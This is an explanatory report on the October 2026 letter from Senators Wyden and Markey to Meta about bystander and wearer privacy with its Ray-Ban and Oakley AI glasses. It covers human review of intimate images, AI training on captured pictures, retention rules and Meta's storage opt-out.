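# The Wyden and Markey letter to Meta about privacy and its AI glasses

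## What are Meta's AI glasses, and who is questioning the company about them?

On 29 October 2026, US Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram. Their letter concerned the camera glasses that Meta sells under the Ray-Ban and Oakley names, and the privacy of both the people who wear them and the people they record. The senators also asked whether Meta keeps the images and uses them to train artificial intelligence. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reported that Meta had until 25 November to answer. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) used a nickname for the product that is common among critics and parts of the press. In November, *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) advised readers on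 how to protect themselves from other people's glasses.

### The product

Meta makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. Their first pair, Ray-Ban Stories, went on sale in 2021. Ray-Ban Meta followed in October 2023, and later came the Oakley models and Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in the lens and a wristband that lets the wearer control it with hand gestures. In June 2026 the partners added a cheaper line under Meta's own name, Meta Glasses. Next Reality's *Meta's $299 AI Glasses* lists starting prices of $299 for that line and $379 for Ray-Ban Meta. Meta calls the whole family "AI glasses", though many journalists call them "smart glasses".

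The camera faces forward. Several microphones pick up the wearer's voice and other audible sound, and open speakers play sound without blocking the ears. The wearer can press a button or say "Hey Meta" to start Meta AI, the company's voice assistant. The wearer needs the Meta AI phone app to set up the glasses and manage their settings.

Meta advertises more than eight hours of battery life for the June line and frames that take prescription lenses. The prescription lenses matter for privacy because a person can put a phone away at the door of a clinic or changing room, but someone who needs the glasses to see must carry a second pair or keep wearing a camera. Meta has also released a model without a camera, which Kashif (2026), in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns*, presents as a response to complaints about its other models.

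The glasses became a mass product only recently. EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year* notes that in February 2025 the company had reported selling two million Ray-Ban Meta pairs since their launch in late 2023. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* adds the two figures to get about nine million. That total is rough because it leaves out Ray-Ban Stories and everything sold in 2026, and it may count the first weeks of 2025 twice. Some of those pairs are presumably unused, though Meta (2026) says millions of people use its glasses every day.

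Nobody counts the people filmed with Meta's AI glasses. They probably outnumber the wearers many times over, since one wearer on a busy street can film dozens of people in a minute.

In October 2026, KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story, reported that growth in sales of the Ray-Ban glasses had slowed in the third quarter from earlier in the year. EssilorLuxottica's shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak a year before, and analysts attributed the fall partly to investors' worries about the glasses, including privacy. Even so, Google planned to launch glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of 2026, and Komando expected a Samsung pair in December. Most of the senators' questions about bystanders would apply to any glasses with a camera and an assistant.

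### What people use them for

Much of the everyday use of the glasses has little to do with the dispute. People use them to listen to music and podcasts, take calls, and shoot photos and video hands-free, which is useful when cycling or holding a child. The assistant also answers general questions aloud, including some that need no picture, such as Meta's example of a cook asking how long to grill scallops, corn and burgers.

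Other uses do need one. Hong writes in *'Feeding the beast'* (2026) that wearers can ask about what they are looking at and have the glasses identify an object or a landmark. The glasses can also translate a conversation live, and Meta lists 20 languages for its own-brand line.

A camera at eye level and an assistant that answers aloud can greatly help blind people and people with poor sight. The wearer can ask the assistant to read a label or describe what is on a table, with both hands free for a cane or a guide dog. The product's critics in the Senate partly agree. When the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) announced an earlier letter to Meta in March, about facial recognition in the glasses, it acknowledged that the technology "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users". Facial recognition software identifies a person by comparing measurements of the face with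 stored ones. The Ray-Ban and Oakley models do not have it, according to Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, an undated FAQ for the shop's staff.

Blind wearers get the most out of the glasses by showing the assistant what is in front of them, which requires the glasses to send pictures to Meta, often with other people in them. A rule that stopped these pictures from leaving the glasses would protect those people but take away the function blind wearers need most. A rule limiting what Meta may do with the pictures afterwards would preserve that function.

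### Wearers, bystanders and the pictures

The terms *wearer* and *bystander* recur throughout the dispute. A *wearer* owns a pair of AI glasses and accepted Meta's terms when setting them up. A *bystander* is a person whom the glasses' camera or microphones pick up and who has accepted no terms. If a tourist wears the glasses to a harbour restaurant, the tourist is the wearer and the waiter is a bystander.

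If the tourist presses the camera button and films the boats, the video is a *gallery capture*, a photo or video that the wearer takes to keep, as with a phone. If the tourist then looks at a plate on the next table and asks the assistant what the dish is, the question is an *AI query*, a request about what the wearer sees, which sends an image to Meta's servers.

Some weeks later, a contractor might open the picture of the plate and check whether the assistant named the dish correctly. This is *human review*, in which people look at or listen to recordings to check the assistant or prepare training data. If the contractor also outlines the plate and types "grilled squid" so that an AI model can learn from the example, that is *annotation*. The two jobs overlap in practice. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* describes annotators who also read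 transcripts to verify the assistant's answers. Meta told the BBC that, to improve the product, contractors may examine some of the material people share with Meta AI, and that it filters the data first, for instance by blurring faces.

Meta's account of privacy relies heavily on the distinction between a gallery capture and an AI query, which a wearer can easily miss. According to a buyer's guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, none of the AI features run on the glasses alone. EFF counts even the spoken command "Hey Meta, start recording" among the features that send footage to Meta, whereas a video started with the button stays on the glasses until it moves to the phone. If EFF is right, two recordings of the same scene can take different routes depending on whether the wearer started them by button or by voice.

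### Why a bystander's position differs

The wearer has at least had a chance to agree. During setup, Meta asks whether the wearer wants to share additional data from the device, and the wearer can change that choice later in the app's privacy menu. The app also lets wearers manage and delete their photos, videos and voice interactions. However, Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* warns that what Meta collects depends on the settings and features in use, and that a wearer cannot always restrict it. A wearer who dislikes the terms can still change a setting, stop using the assistant or return the product.

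The waiter in the restaurant can do none of this. The waiter has no settings menu to open and would have to learn that an image existed before asking anyone to delete it. In CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*, a woman whom a stranger had secretly filmed said, "I had no say". According to Fortune (2026), a wearer may have agreed to let Meta review shared material or use it to improve its products, but the people in the footage may not have agreed to anything.

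Lawyers suing Meta in California take the argument further. In a complaint that Hong quotes, they argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed has not consented to what happens to the recording afterward, because Meta has made no effort to tell bystanders that it stores such recordings or that workers overseas may inspect them. Meta disputes the lawsuit's allegations. The lawyers' reasoning has some force however the case ends, because agreeing to appear in a friend's holiday video is different from agreeing to the footage being used to train AI.

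For two decades, people have appeared in the background of phone pictures without consenting, and plenty of those pictures end up on a company's servers. Gallery captures from the glasses raise the same problem, but the glasses differ from phones in two ways. First, someone who films with a phone usually has to hold it up, while smart glasses are, in the words of Markey's office, "often indistinguishable from regular glasses". A bystander therefore depends on the recording light, a small LED on the frame, which Meta reserves for gallery captures and streaming, according to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026). Second, a phone user normally takes a picture and then decides whether to send it anywhere, whereas an AI query on the glasses works by sending the picture to Meta.

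The senators also ask about wearers, because accepting the terms does not settle everything for them. A wearer can forget that the glasses are on, or not know that they are recording. Some owners who have sued Meta claim they were often unaware that their glasses had captured private moments. Yildirim reports that other owners complained in online forums in October 2026 that the glasses had begun recording their conversations without consent after a software update. Meta said it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause. Someone who wears the glasses to work can also be a bystander at home, if their partner has a pair.

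### The two senators

Wyden and Markey are both Democrats. Markey sits on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, whose responsibilities include consumer protection. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee and a member of the Intelligence Committee, where he has spent years questioning government surveillance.

Markey's work on privacy has mostly concerned children. In 1998, as a member of the House of Representatives, he wrote the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which limits what websites may collect from children under 13. He and the Republican senator Bill Cassidy reintroduced an update to it in March 2025, and the Commerce Committee passed the bill unanimously that June. Markey has also written to Zuckerberg regularly. The Office of Senator Edward Markey lists a March 2023 letter in which he and Senator Richard Blumenthal called on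 Meta to drop its plan to open Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality platform, to teenagers. That December, he and Cassidy sent another letter accusing the company of intentionally evading COPPA.

Before they wrote about the glasses, Wyden and Markey joined Senator Ben Ray Luján in urging Apple and Google to remove the social network X and its AI tool Grok from their app stores. Users had made Grok produce sexualised pictures of real women and children, as Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* records. Markey, Wyden and Jeff Merkley, the other senator from Oregon, wrote the March 2026 letter on facial recognition.

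The October letter raises both concerns, cameras in public and sexual images, because some of the footage shows people undressed or having sex. Such images are called nonconsensual intimate imagery when someone takes, shares or uses them without the consent of the person shown. On 18 November, a week before Meta's deadline, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) published a letter to Zuckerberg on the same subject, about advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for "nudify" apps, which digitally undress people in ordinary photographs.

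## What does the letter say, and what does it ask?

The letter is best dated to Thursday, 29 October 2026. That date appears in the name of the file on Wyden's Senate website and on Markey's press release, which Targeted News Service republished. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* also dates the start of the senators' inquiry to Thursday. Only Cole (2026) writes, in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*, that they sent the letter on Wednesday. 404 Media, a technology news site, published her article at six on Thursday morning, so she had probably received a copy the day before. The one-day difference doesn't affect the dispute.

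### What Meta knew, and what it sold

The senators' broadest charge, as Yildirim quotes it, is that Meta identified risks to bystanders' privacy and to vulnerable groups before it launched its first glasses in 2021, and then went ahead with "a product tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders".

Company records could establish what Meta knew in 2021 about the risks of its glasses. That knowledge would count against Meta only if the company then did too little. A careful company looks for risks before a launch, and finding none in glasses with a camera would look worse than finding some. Judging whether Meta did enough would require knowing what it changed before the launch and which risks it accepted.

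"Tailor-made" is harder to defend. Read literally, it means that Meta designed the glasses to invade privacy, yet Meta fitted them with a recording light. According to Fortune (2026), the company says that wearers cannot switch the light off and that the camera stops working if something covers the light. A milder charge, which requires no claim about motive, would be that the glasses suit covert filming and that Meta had reason to expect this. Gene Kang, a partner at the law firm Rivkin Radler, came close to this charge when he told Fortune that the problem was not necessarily the technology but that people don't know a camera could be filming them.

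The 2021 date also limits the scope of the charge. The first glasses had a camera, but UploadVR reports that Meta did not begin rolling out AI queries about what the wearer sees until early 2024. Anyone assessing the glasses in 2021 could have foreseen covert filming, but would have had much less reason to examine what happens when an assistant sends pictures to a server and a contractor opens them. For that part of the senators' case, the risks Meta identified before 2024 are more relevant than those it identified before 2021.

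The letter's complaint about covert filming is separate from its complaint about contractors who look at intimate pictures to train AI. On covert filming, Wyden and Markey cite an October 2025 investigation into men who wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film massage parlour workers. It was published by 404 Media, Cole's outlet, which is both a source for the letter and a reporter of it. The wearer does the harm in these cases, while Meta supplies the camera and often the platform where the video ends up. When contractors look at intimate pictures, the harm comes from Meta's own operation, and the wearer may be as surprised as the bystander. The two problems need mostly different remedies. A brighter recording light does nothing for a picture that is already on Meta's servers, and a ban on training with bystanders' pictures would not stop a man from posting a video on Instagram.

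### Keeping images for AI training

The senators first support their complaint about training by citing Meta's own disclosures. They write that, according to these disclosures, images from the glasses' visual AI features "may be retained and used to train AI systems", partly with the help of human reviewers.

Meta's disclosure that something "may be" done shows that Meta has reserved the right to do it, but not how often Meta does it or whether any particular intimate picture went into a training set. UploadVR provides some evidence of actual use. It reports that Meta sends a portion of the assistant's answers to contractors, who rate them for usefulness and accuracy, and that Meta uses the ratings to improve the assistant. For intimate pictures, the senators rely on press accounts of what contractors in Kenya saw, and they qualify these accounts with "reported" and "reportedly."

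Markey's press office was less careful. The headline on its release, as republished by Targeted News Service, lists "Use of Intimate Images for AI Training" among the subjects of the senators' questions to Zuckerberg, as if that use were established. The line below it says Meta has failed to explain how sensitive images are used in training. That claim is easier to support, because it faults Meta for not explaining a practice whose extent outsiders can't measure.

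The senators also argue that keeping intimate material for AI development extends the time during which someone can access, disclose or misuse it, and "exploits people's highly sensitive information for Meta's commercial benefit".

That sentence contains two objections. The first is that stored images could be stolen or leaked. If Meta deletes a picture of someone undressing as soon as the assistant has replied, nobody can steal it a year later, but a hacker or a careless contractor could still expose a copy kept in a training set. Tight access controls and early deletion would reduce this risk but not remove it. The second objection is that Meta exploits people by making a stranger's nakedness into material for a product. Security measures would not address this objection, which applies even if nothing ever leaks.

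Meta could reasonably defend training on pictures of soup tins and street signs by saying that it benefits wearers, including the blind wearers who depend on the assistant most. That defence is weak for pictures of people undressing, which the assistant scarcely needs in order to read a label. The one exception is a filter that recognises nudity so that Meta can discard it. The filter has to learn from examples, but Meta could use pictures of people who agreed.

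### The argument about human review

In a passage Cole quotes, Wyden and Markey condemn human review of pictures from the glasses when it means "exposing unsuspecting individuals' intimate moments to strangers for AI training". "Human review to fulfill a service knowingly requested by the person depicted" is acceptable to them, or at least much less troubling.

Suppose a woman wearing the glasses looks at a rash on her own arm and asks what it might be. If the service openly employed human helpers and she knew it, a helper who looked at her arm would be doing what she asked for. A contractor who opens the same picture a month later and outlines the rash for a training set would not, because she already has her answer and the contractor is working for Meta and its future customers. If the arm belongs to a stranger on a bus, even the helper fails the senators' test, because the stranger requested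 nothing. The senators wrote "the person depicted" rather than "the user", which puts almost every picture of a bystander outside the acceptable category, whatever the purpose of the review.

This is a demanding test for Meta's existing practice. The contractors whom UploadVR describes rate answers that the assistant has already given, so their work does not fulfil the wearer's request, even when the wearer is the only person in the picture. In a statement to the BBC, which TechRound reproduces, Meta gives the aim as "to improve people's experience with the glasses". Training the assistant is part of providing it under that wording but not under the senators', so little of what the contractors do may be acceptable to the senators.

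The whole argument can be set out in steps:

1. The glasses capture intimate images of wearers and bystanders (factual).
2. Meta may keep images from AI queries and train AI on them, and people look at some of these images along the way (factual).
3. Some of the images that contractors saw were intimate (factual).
4. Most bystanders in such images, and some wearers, did not consent to this use (partly factual, since it also depends on what counts as consent).
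5. Using a person's intimate image to develop AI without that person's consent invades their privacy, whether or not the image leaks (moral).
6. The longer Meta keeps an image, the more chances there are for someone to leak or misuse it (factual).
7. A company should not expose people to that danger for its own profit (moral).
8. So Meta wrongs the people in these images, and it owes the public an account of how it prevents this (conclusion).

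Few people would dispute that longer storage means longer exposure, and Meta's disclosures support the claim about what it may keep. The third step is the weakest factually because it rests on workers' accounts to journalists and on allegations in a lawsuit that Meta contests, and neither gives a good idea of how common such images are.

The senators write that a lack of consent is "inherently the case for most bystanders", which is close to true by definition. It is harder to say whether wearers have consented, because Meta can point to the terms they accepted. However, Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, observes that many people hear "AI" and assume that software does all the processing, although many commercial systems rely partly on human reviewers. A wearer might therefore have agreed to the terms without imagining that a person could review their data. Whether that agreement still counts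 as consent is a question of law and ethics that data about the glasses can't settle.

The senators' privacy principle does not depend on whether the person in the footage is recognized. A defender of Meta would probably challenge this premise, arguing that nobody loses anything if a filter has blurred the face and the reviewer is a stranger on another continent. Ordinary intuition mostly supports the senators, since people mind a stranger watching them undress through a window even if the stranger never learns their name. That intuition is weaker when no human sees the images. Wyden and Markey call the use of intimate imagery for AI development an invasion of privacy in itself, which would cover training that involves only machines. Their strongest language, though, is about strangers seeing naked bodies, and Barnes & Thornburg note that a person may judge a machine's analysis and a remote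 contractor's inspection quite differently. Removing human reviewers would satisfy someone who objects only to being seen by people, but someone who accepts the senators' full premise would want Meta to stop using the images altogether.

### The questions

When Meta opened pre-orders for Ray-Ban Meta in September 2023, it promised "privacy at their core" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses*). Wyden and Markey write that the company's professed commitment "rings hollow" unless it can demonstrate meaningful steps to keep its products and practices from facilitating these harms. Their questions put the burden on Meta to provide that evidence. Between them, Yildirim and Cole report five groups of questions, and Cole mentions several more about the glasses' safety and design.

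The senators ask whether Meta carried out detailed human rights due diligence and safety testing before it released the glasses. Under the United Nations' 2011 guiding principles for business, human rights due diligence means that a company works out whom its activities could harm, acts to prevent the harm, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. Meta could answer the senators' question with just a yes. A full answer would include the assessments and say who wrote them and when. It would also name the outside groups that Meta consulted, such as organisations for victims of stalking, and state what Meta changed in response to each risk, or admit that it changed nothing. One assessment would not be enough, because the glasses of 2021 and the visual assistant of 2024 raise different problems. Useful test results would include how many people standing three metres away noticed the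 recording light in sunshine, and how long a tester with ordinary tools needed to disable it.

More narrowly, Wyden and Markey ask whether Meta specifically evaluated the potential for the glasses "to facilitate voyeurism, nonconsensual intimate image capture, or similar privacy invasions". The word "specifically" means that Meta could not answer by pointing to a general privacy review. It would have to produce an evaluation that considered a wearer in a changing room, a clinic or a bedroom, and say what it concluded. Meta also has evidence from after the launch that few other camera makers have, because so many of the videos appear on its own platforms. It could state how many complaints Instagram and Facebook have received about footage from the glasses, how many videos they removed and how long the removals took.

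Wyden and Markey ask what Meta currently does, if anything, to prevent the nonconsensual "capture, disclosure, or processing of sensitive and intimate imagery". Each of the three needs its own answer. The recording light is a safeguard against covert capture, though one expert told Fortune that manufacturers are making such devices safe for the buyer but not for the people nearby. Disclosure depends on who at Meta and its contractors can open an image, and on whether Meta logs each time someone does. Processing is the hardest to address, because a filter on Meta's servers has to process an intimate picture to recognise it. Only a filter on the glasses or the phone could keep the picture from reaching Meta.

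A full answer about the filter that Meta says it applies before contractors see an image would give both its error rate and the number of images it processes, because both are needed to estimate how many intimate images contractors see. In a hypothetical case where the filter processed a million images in a year and 1 percent were intimate, catching 99 percent of those would still let 100 through. Meta could supply the real numbers.

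The senators also ask which imagery Meta uses for AI training, and are trying to get a definite answer in place of "may be". A complete reply would separately cover images from AI queries, gallery captures that a wearer has backed up or shared, livestreams, and sound. For each, it would state whether Meta trains on the material by default or only if the wearer opts in, how long Meta keeps the copy, and whether people label it. It would also need to explain what Meta does with a picture once someone notices that it is intimate, because deleting it, keeping it out of training, and only hiding it from reviewers are different outcomes for the person in it.

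The senators also ask whether people can have their biometric and other data deleted if the glasses captured it. Biometric data include the face measurements used in facial recognition. According to Computer Weekly, one of the main points of the earlier March letter on facial recognition was whether both owners and the people they film can request deletion. Wearers can delete their own recordings in the app, but they don't learn from the app whether this also removes copies that a contractor has already labelled, or whether it affects a model already trained on them.

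The request is hard to carry out for bystanders. To find every picture of a particular stranger, Meta would have to search its stored images by face, using the same technology that Markey and Wyden warned against in March. Alternatively, the bystander could give a time and place and Meta could look for glasses that were there, but that would mean searching the locations or images of wearers who have done nothing wrong. To answer seriously, Meta would have to choose a method and describe its drawbacks. It might instead conclude that it should delete bystanders' images early and by default, so that nobody has to ask.

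Parts of the March letter leave less room for a vague answer than the reported October questions did. In the text published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), the senators asked separately how Meta would get express consent from wearers, how it would get consent from everyone else in view, how it would notify those people, and how long it would keep the data. A company can answer a broad question about its safeguards with general assurances, but that is harder to do when it is asked how it would get consent from a passer-by, because a missing answer is easy to see.

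Mangalam reports a deadline of 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving. That gave Meta 27 days to respond, compared with 20 for the March letter. A large company might need most of that time to count images by type. The questions about due diligence and testing should take much less time to answer, because they concern whether Meta did this work before it put the glasses on sale.

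## What happens to an image after the glasses take it?

Meta handles a picture differently depending on which feature took it and on the wearer's settings. The table draws on Meta's privacy policy for its headsets and glasses (Meta, 2025), the company's help pages, and Engadget's August 2026 account of what Meta can access. "Storage" means the "Store visual data from AI experiences" setting, which Meta announced in September 2026.

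| Recording | What reaches Meta | How long Meta keeps it | Human review and AI training | How the wearer deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery capture | Nothing, unless the wearer shares it | Does not apply | Neither | From the phone |
| Gallery capture, cloud media on | A copy of the photo or video | 30 days | No training, according to Meta | In the app's gallery |
| AI query or live AI, storage on | The image and the question | The policy sets no limit for the image | Both possible | The app deletes live AI transcripts; the effect on images is unclear |
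| AI query or live AI, storage off | The image and the question | Meta says it does not store the image | Neither, for the image | No stored image to delete |
| Voice recording | Sound and a transcript | Up to a year, or 90 days after Meta detects an accidental recording | Both | In the app's voice activity log |

### Photos and videos for the gallery

Meta promises in its July 2026 answers to common questions that only the wearer can see photos and videos taken for the gallery, unless the wearer shares them. The file is first stored on the glasses. When the wearer imports it, it passes through a temporary cache in the Meta AI app and is saved with the phone's other photos, and the app removes it from the glasses, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*.

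If an optional setting called cloud media is on, the app automatically sends gallery captures to Meta's servers. Some features need this setting, such as telling the glasses to send a photo to a friend. Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses* gives the 30-day limit and says that deleting a picture in the app's gallery also deletes it from the cloud and the phone's photo app.

Meta told Engadget that it does not train AI on the content of wearers' photos and videos, whatever the cloud setting. Its other statements are less clear. In April 2025, a spokesperson made an exception for pictures shared with Meta AI, a cloud service or a third-party product, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). The Sunglass Hut FAQ also says that anything shared with "cloud services" is subject to those services' policies. The privacy policy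 is more consistent with the statement to Engadget, because it mentions training only in connection with the assistant and describes cloud processing as support for photo and video features. But the policy does not explicitly rule out training on cloud media, and doing so would give wearers a stronger assurance than a spokesperson's statement.

A gallery capture can also become an AI query if the wearer takes a picture with the button and, within a few seconds, says "Hey Meta" and asks about it. Meta's example is asking for a funny caption for a photo of a dog chasing its tail. Asking shares the photo with Meta AI, so the rules for AI queries apply.

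EFF's warning about videos started by voice may be too broad. Meta keeps the spoken command, such as "Hey Meta, start recording," but according to the Sunglass Hut FAQ, it does not use photos and videos in the wearer's gallery to develop AI, even those taken by voice command.

### Pictures the assistant needs

When a wearer says "Hey Meta, look and..." followed by a question, the glasses take a photo for the assistant to analyse. The photo does not appear in the wearer's camera roll. Engadget explains that Meta stores it and that contractors may review and label it to train the company's AI. The assistant may also use the wearer's general location to answer. Under the policy, Meta may share the question or the photo with outside companies, which it lists in its online Privacy Center. EssilorLuxottica does not collect wearers' photos or videos.

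Meta gives a retention period of 30 days for cloud media and a year for voice, but the glasses section of its policy gives none for images from AI queries. For bystanders, this is the most important missing figure, because AI queries are the main way their pictures reach Meta without anyone choosing to post them.

Live AI is a mode for longer conversations with the assistant. According to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the camera and microphone stay active throughout a session so that the assistant can answer faster and follow what the wearer sees. Pausing the session turns both off. A ten-minute session may capture everybody who comes through the door, rather than just the people nearby when the wearer asks a single question. The wearer can delete the transcripts of these sessions in the app, but the help page doesn't mention deleting the images.

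Autocapture works similarly, but the wearer doesn't ask anything. According to Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses*, the assistant examines a continuous series of low-resolution images and records a clip when it recognises a moment worth keeping, such as a birthday cake or a goal. The clip is a gallery capture. The low-resolution images resemble those of live AI, so the storage setting probably covers them too, though it would help if Meta confirmed this.

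Bystanders may get no signal that any of this is happening. Meta explains in its paper on bystander privacy that it leaves the recording light off for AI features because people would stop noticing a light that blinked for long periods. The exception is the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta, from 2023, whose light comes on whenever the camera is in use. According to the Sunglass Hut FAQ, however, the light stays on throughout a live AI session. Meta may have changed the rule for live AI after it published the paper in July 2025. Bystanders should still expect no light when the wearer of a newer pair asks a single question.

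In place of the light, Meta promises steps such as removing "key identifiable information". Bystanders can turn away or object when they see a light, but they can't check whether Meta blurred a face on its servers.

### Voice recordings and the October fault

Separate rules apply to the assistant's voice recordings. These contain the wearer's words and any background sound, which can include other people talking. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company stores recordings and transcripts by default and uses them to improve its products, with the help of trained reviewers. Meta changes the pitch of the voices before reviewers listen, which makes a speaker harder to recognise but does not hide a name or an address spoken aloud.

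Wearers in the United States can't turn this storage off, though those in the EU can, according to Engadget. American wearers have to delete recordings in the voice activity log, one by one or all at once. Meta says it stops using a recording to improve its products once the wearer deletes it.

Meta has a separate rule for live translation, which has changed. Under the US policy of October 2025, the glasses and the phone app process the audio. Under the Canadian version, which took effect in June 2026, Meta's servers may process it as well, though Meta still promises to delete the audio when the wearer stops using the feature. The person talking with the wearer through live translation is a bystander too, and may be discussing something as private as a medical problem.

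Sometimes the glasses mistake another sound for "Hey Meta" and start recording, which Meta calls a "false wake". Meta deletes these recordings within 90 days of detecting the error. If its systems never detect the error, the recording could stay on the servers for up to a year, like any other recording.

Yildirim described more serious complaints from October 2026 that glasses were recording conversations unprompted after a software update. Meta said it had fixed the fault.

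A fix prevents new recordings but does not delete the old ones. If Meta's systems classed the October recordings as false wakes, the 90-day rule should remove them. If they were classed as ordinary requests, reviewers could listen to them for up to a year. Meta could clarify this by saying how many pairs the fault affected and whether it has deleted the recordings. Until it does, owners can check their logs, but the people they were talking to can't.

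### How Meta changed the rules

Soon after the AI-powered Ray-Ban glasses went on sale, Meta confirmed that they could collect visual data from images and video, according to TweakTown's *Meta confirms new Ray-Ban Meta AI glasses can harvest what wearers see*. In April 2025 Meta changed the default settings to collect more, and in September 2026 it let wearers opt out of having images stored.

On 29 April 2025, Meta emailed owners of Ray-Ban Meta about two changes. The first was that Meta AI with camera use would now be "always enabled on your glasses unless you turn off 'Hey Meta'", according to the email quoted in MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025). The assistant could use the camera whenever the wearer asked something that called for a picture, but the camera did not film all day. To prevent the assistant from using the camera, the wearer had to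 give up the voice command altogether.

The second change removed the option to use the assistant without Meta storing voice recordings on its servers. Wearers who didn't want Meta to keep their recordings then had to delete them by hand.

In September 2026, at its annual Connect event, Meta gave wearers some control over images through a setting that lets them opt out (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). According to a Meta help page relayed in The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026), the setting covers the frames that the glasses take when a wearer asks about something in view, including through live AI. If the wearer turns it off, Meta does not store those images, show them to human reviewers or use them for training. The only drawback Meta mentions is that visual reminders may be less available.

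The setting has large gaps:

- It applies only to future images. A wearer who turns it off today does nothing about pictures Meta has already processed.
- It does not cover voice recordings, which in the United States Meta goes on storing.
- It does not cover what the wearer shares with Meta AI through Messenger or Instagram.
- It does not cover metadata, which includes the camera's exposure settings and text descriptions of the image written by AI.

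Meta has not promised to delete text descriptions of images, a gap that matters most to bystanders. Meta could discard a picture and still keep a sentence describing who was in it and what they were doing. A description such as "a woman undressing beside a hospital bed" is sensitive, even though it reveals much less than a photograph and would rarely identify a stranger.

Storage appears to be on by default. Bell and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta looks to reassure AI users it can be trusted*, both describe the choice as an opt-out, which normally means the company goes ahead unless the customer objects. The News International adds that wearers can make the choice during setup or when the app prompts them, but doesn't say which option is selected at the start. A new owner who has to press "yes" or "no" is in a better position than one who has to find a switch in a menu. The setting's name, "Store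 visual data", sounds like a backup feature, so a wearer could easily leave it on without realising that it also allows strangers to look at the pictures.

Meta also announced that it was extending Private Processing to the glasses. This system handles data in the cloud without Meta being able to read it. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. An outside company relays each request so that Meta can't easily link it to an account. Before sending anything personal, the glasses check the server's hardware and software against a public record, and don't connect if the check fails. The server then processes the data in a sealed environment designed to prevent Meta from accessing it. Anything kept for later is encrypted with a key that the wearer's device supplies.

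If every AI query went through Private Processing, contractors would have nothing to review. The storage setting would also be pointless, because Meta cannot train on pictures it cannot read. Meta introduced the setting and Private Processing in the same week, which suggests that at least some AI queries still run on ordinary servers. Pogorelec lists the uses of Private Processing as live transcription, search and long-term memory of what the wearer has seen and heard. The system would protect bystanders from Meta's reviewers, but a wearer's glasses could still keep a record of a conversation with a bystander for a long time, and Meta would be unable to find it if the bystander asked for its deletion.

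### A café worker in three pictures

Suppose a café worker is standing at the counter in front of a menu board when a customer comes in wearing a recent pair of Meta's glasses.

**The wearer takes a photo to keep.** The recording light blinks briefly, and the photo goes to the wearer's phone. Meta receives a copy only if cloud media is on, and it keeps that copy for 30 days. If the worker notices the light, they can ask the wearer to delete the photo, but the wearer can refuse. Deleting the photo in the app's gallery also removes the cloud copy. If the wearer posts the photo on Instagram and the worker sees it, the worker can report it there.

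**The wearer has storage on and asks which cake on the board has no nuts.** The light probably stays off. A picture of the board and the worker goes to Meta, which may keep it for a period it hasn't specified, show it to a contractor and use it for training. Meta says it first takes steps to remove identifying information, but blurring the worker's face might leave a name badge or the café's logo readable. Meta also keeps the spoken question and anything the worker was saying at the time.

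The worker can do very little, mostly because they don't know the picture exists. Even if they guess and complain, the wearer has no photo in the camera roll to show them or delete. The worker can write to Meta, but would have to describe a picture they've never seen, taken by a customer whose name they don't know. Whether Meta must then delete it depends on the law where the worker lives.

**The wearer asks the same question with storage off.** The picture still goes to Meta, because the assistant needs it to read the board. Meta says it does not store the picture, so contractors should not see it and Meta should not train models on it. Meta may keep a text description of the scene, and in the United States it still keeps the voice recording for up to a year unless the wearer deletes it. The worker could ask the wearer to delete the recording, but may not know it exists.

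A worker behind the counter cannot tell the second case from the third. In both, the customer glances up, asks a question and hears an answer. Whether Meta has kept the worker's picture depends on a setting the wearer chose, perhaps months earlier.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, described the same difficulty in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). Sardeli said that even people who learned of a recording would have to walk up to the wearer and ask them to delete it. Theresia Crone, a law student and activist, told Soares that it is very hard to prove that a company has trained AI on a particular person's data. The worker can't inspect a training set, and a finished model does not normally come with a list of the people whose pictures were used to train it.

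### Do Meta's disclosures support the senators?

Wyden and Markey are right about what Meta's disclosures allow it to do with AI queries. Under its policy, Meta may use media and voice recordings from the assistant to improve "the Meta AI service and the models that power it". Meta has acknowledged that contractors review some of this material.

The September setting is even better evidence than the policy that Meta stores, reviews and trains on these images. Companies often reserve rights they never use, but Meta probably wouldn't offer to stop doing these things if it did none of them. Bell (2026) tells owners in *How to stop Meta training its AI models* that the setting affects whether workers can review photos and videos from their glasses.

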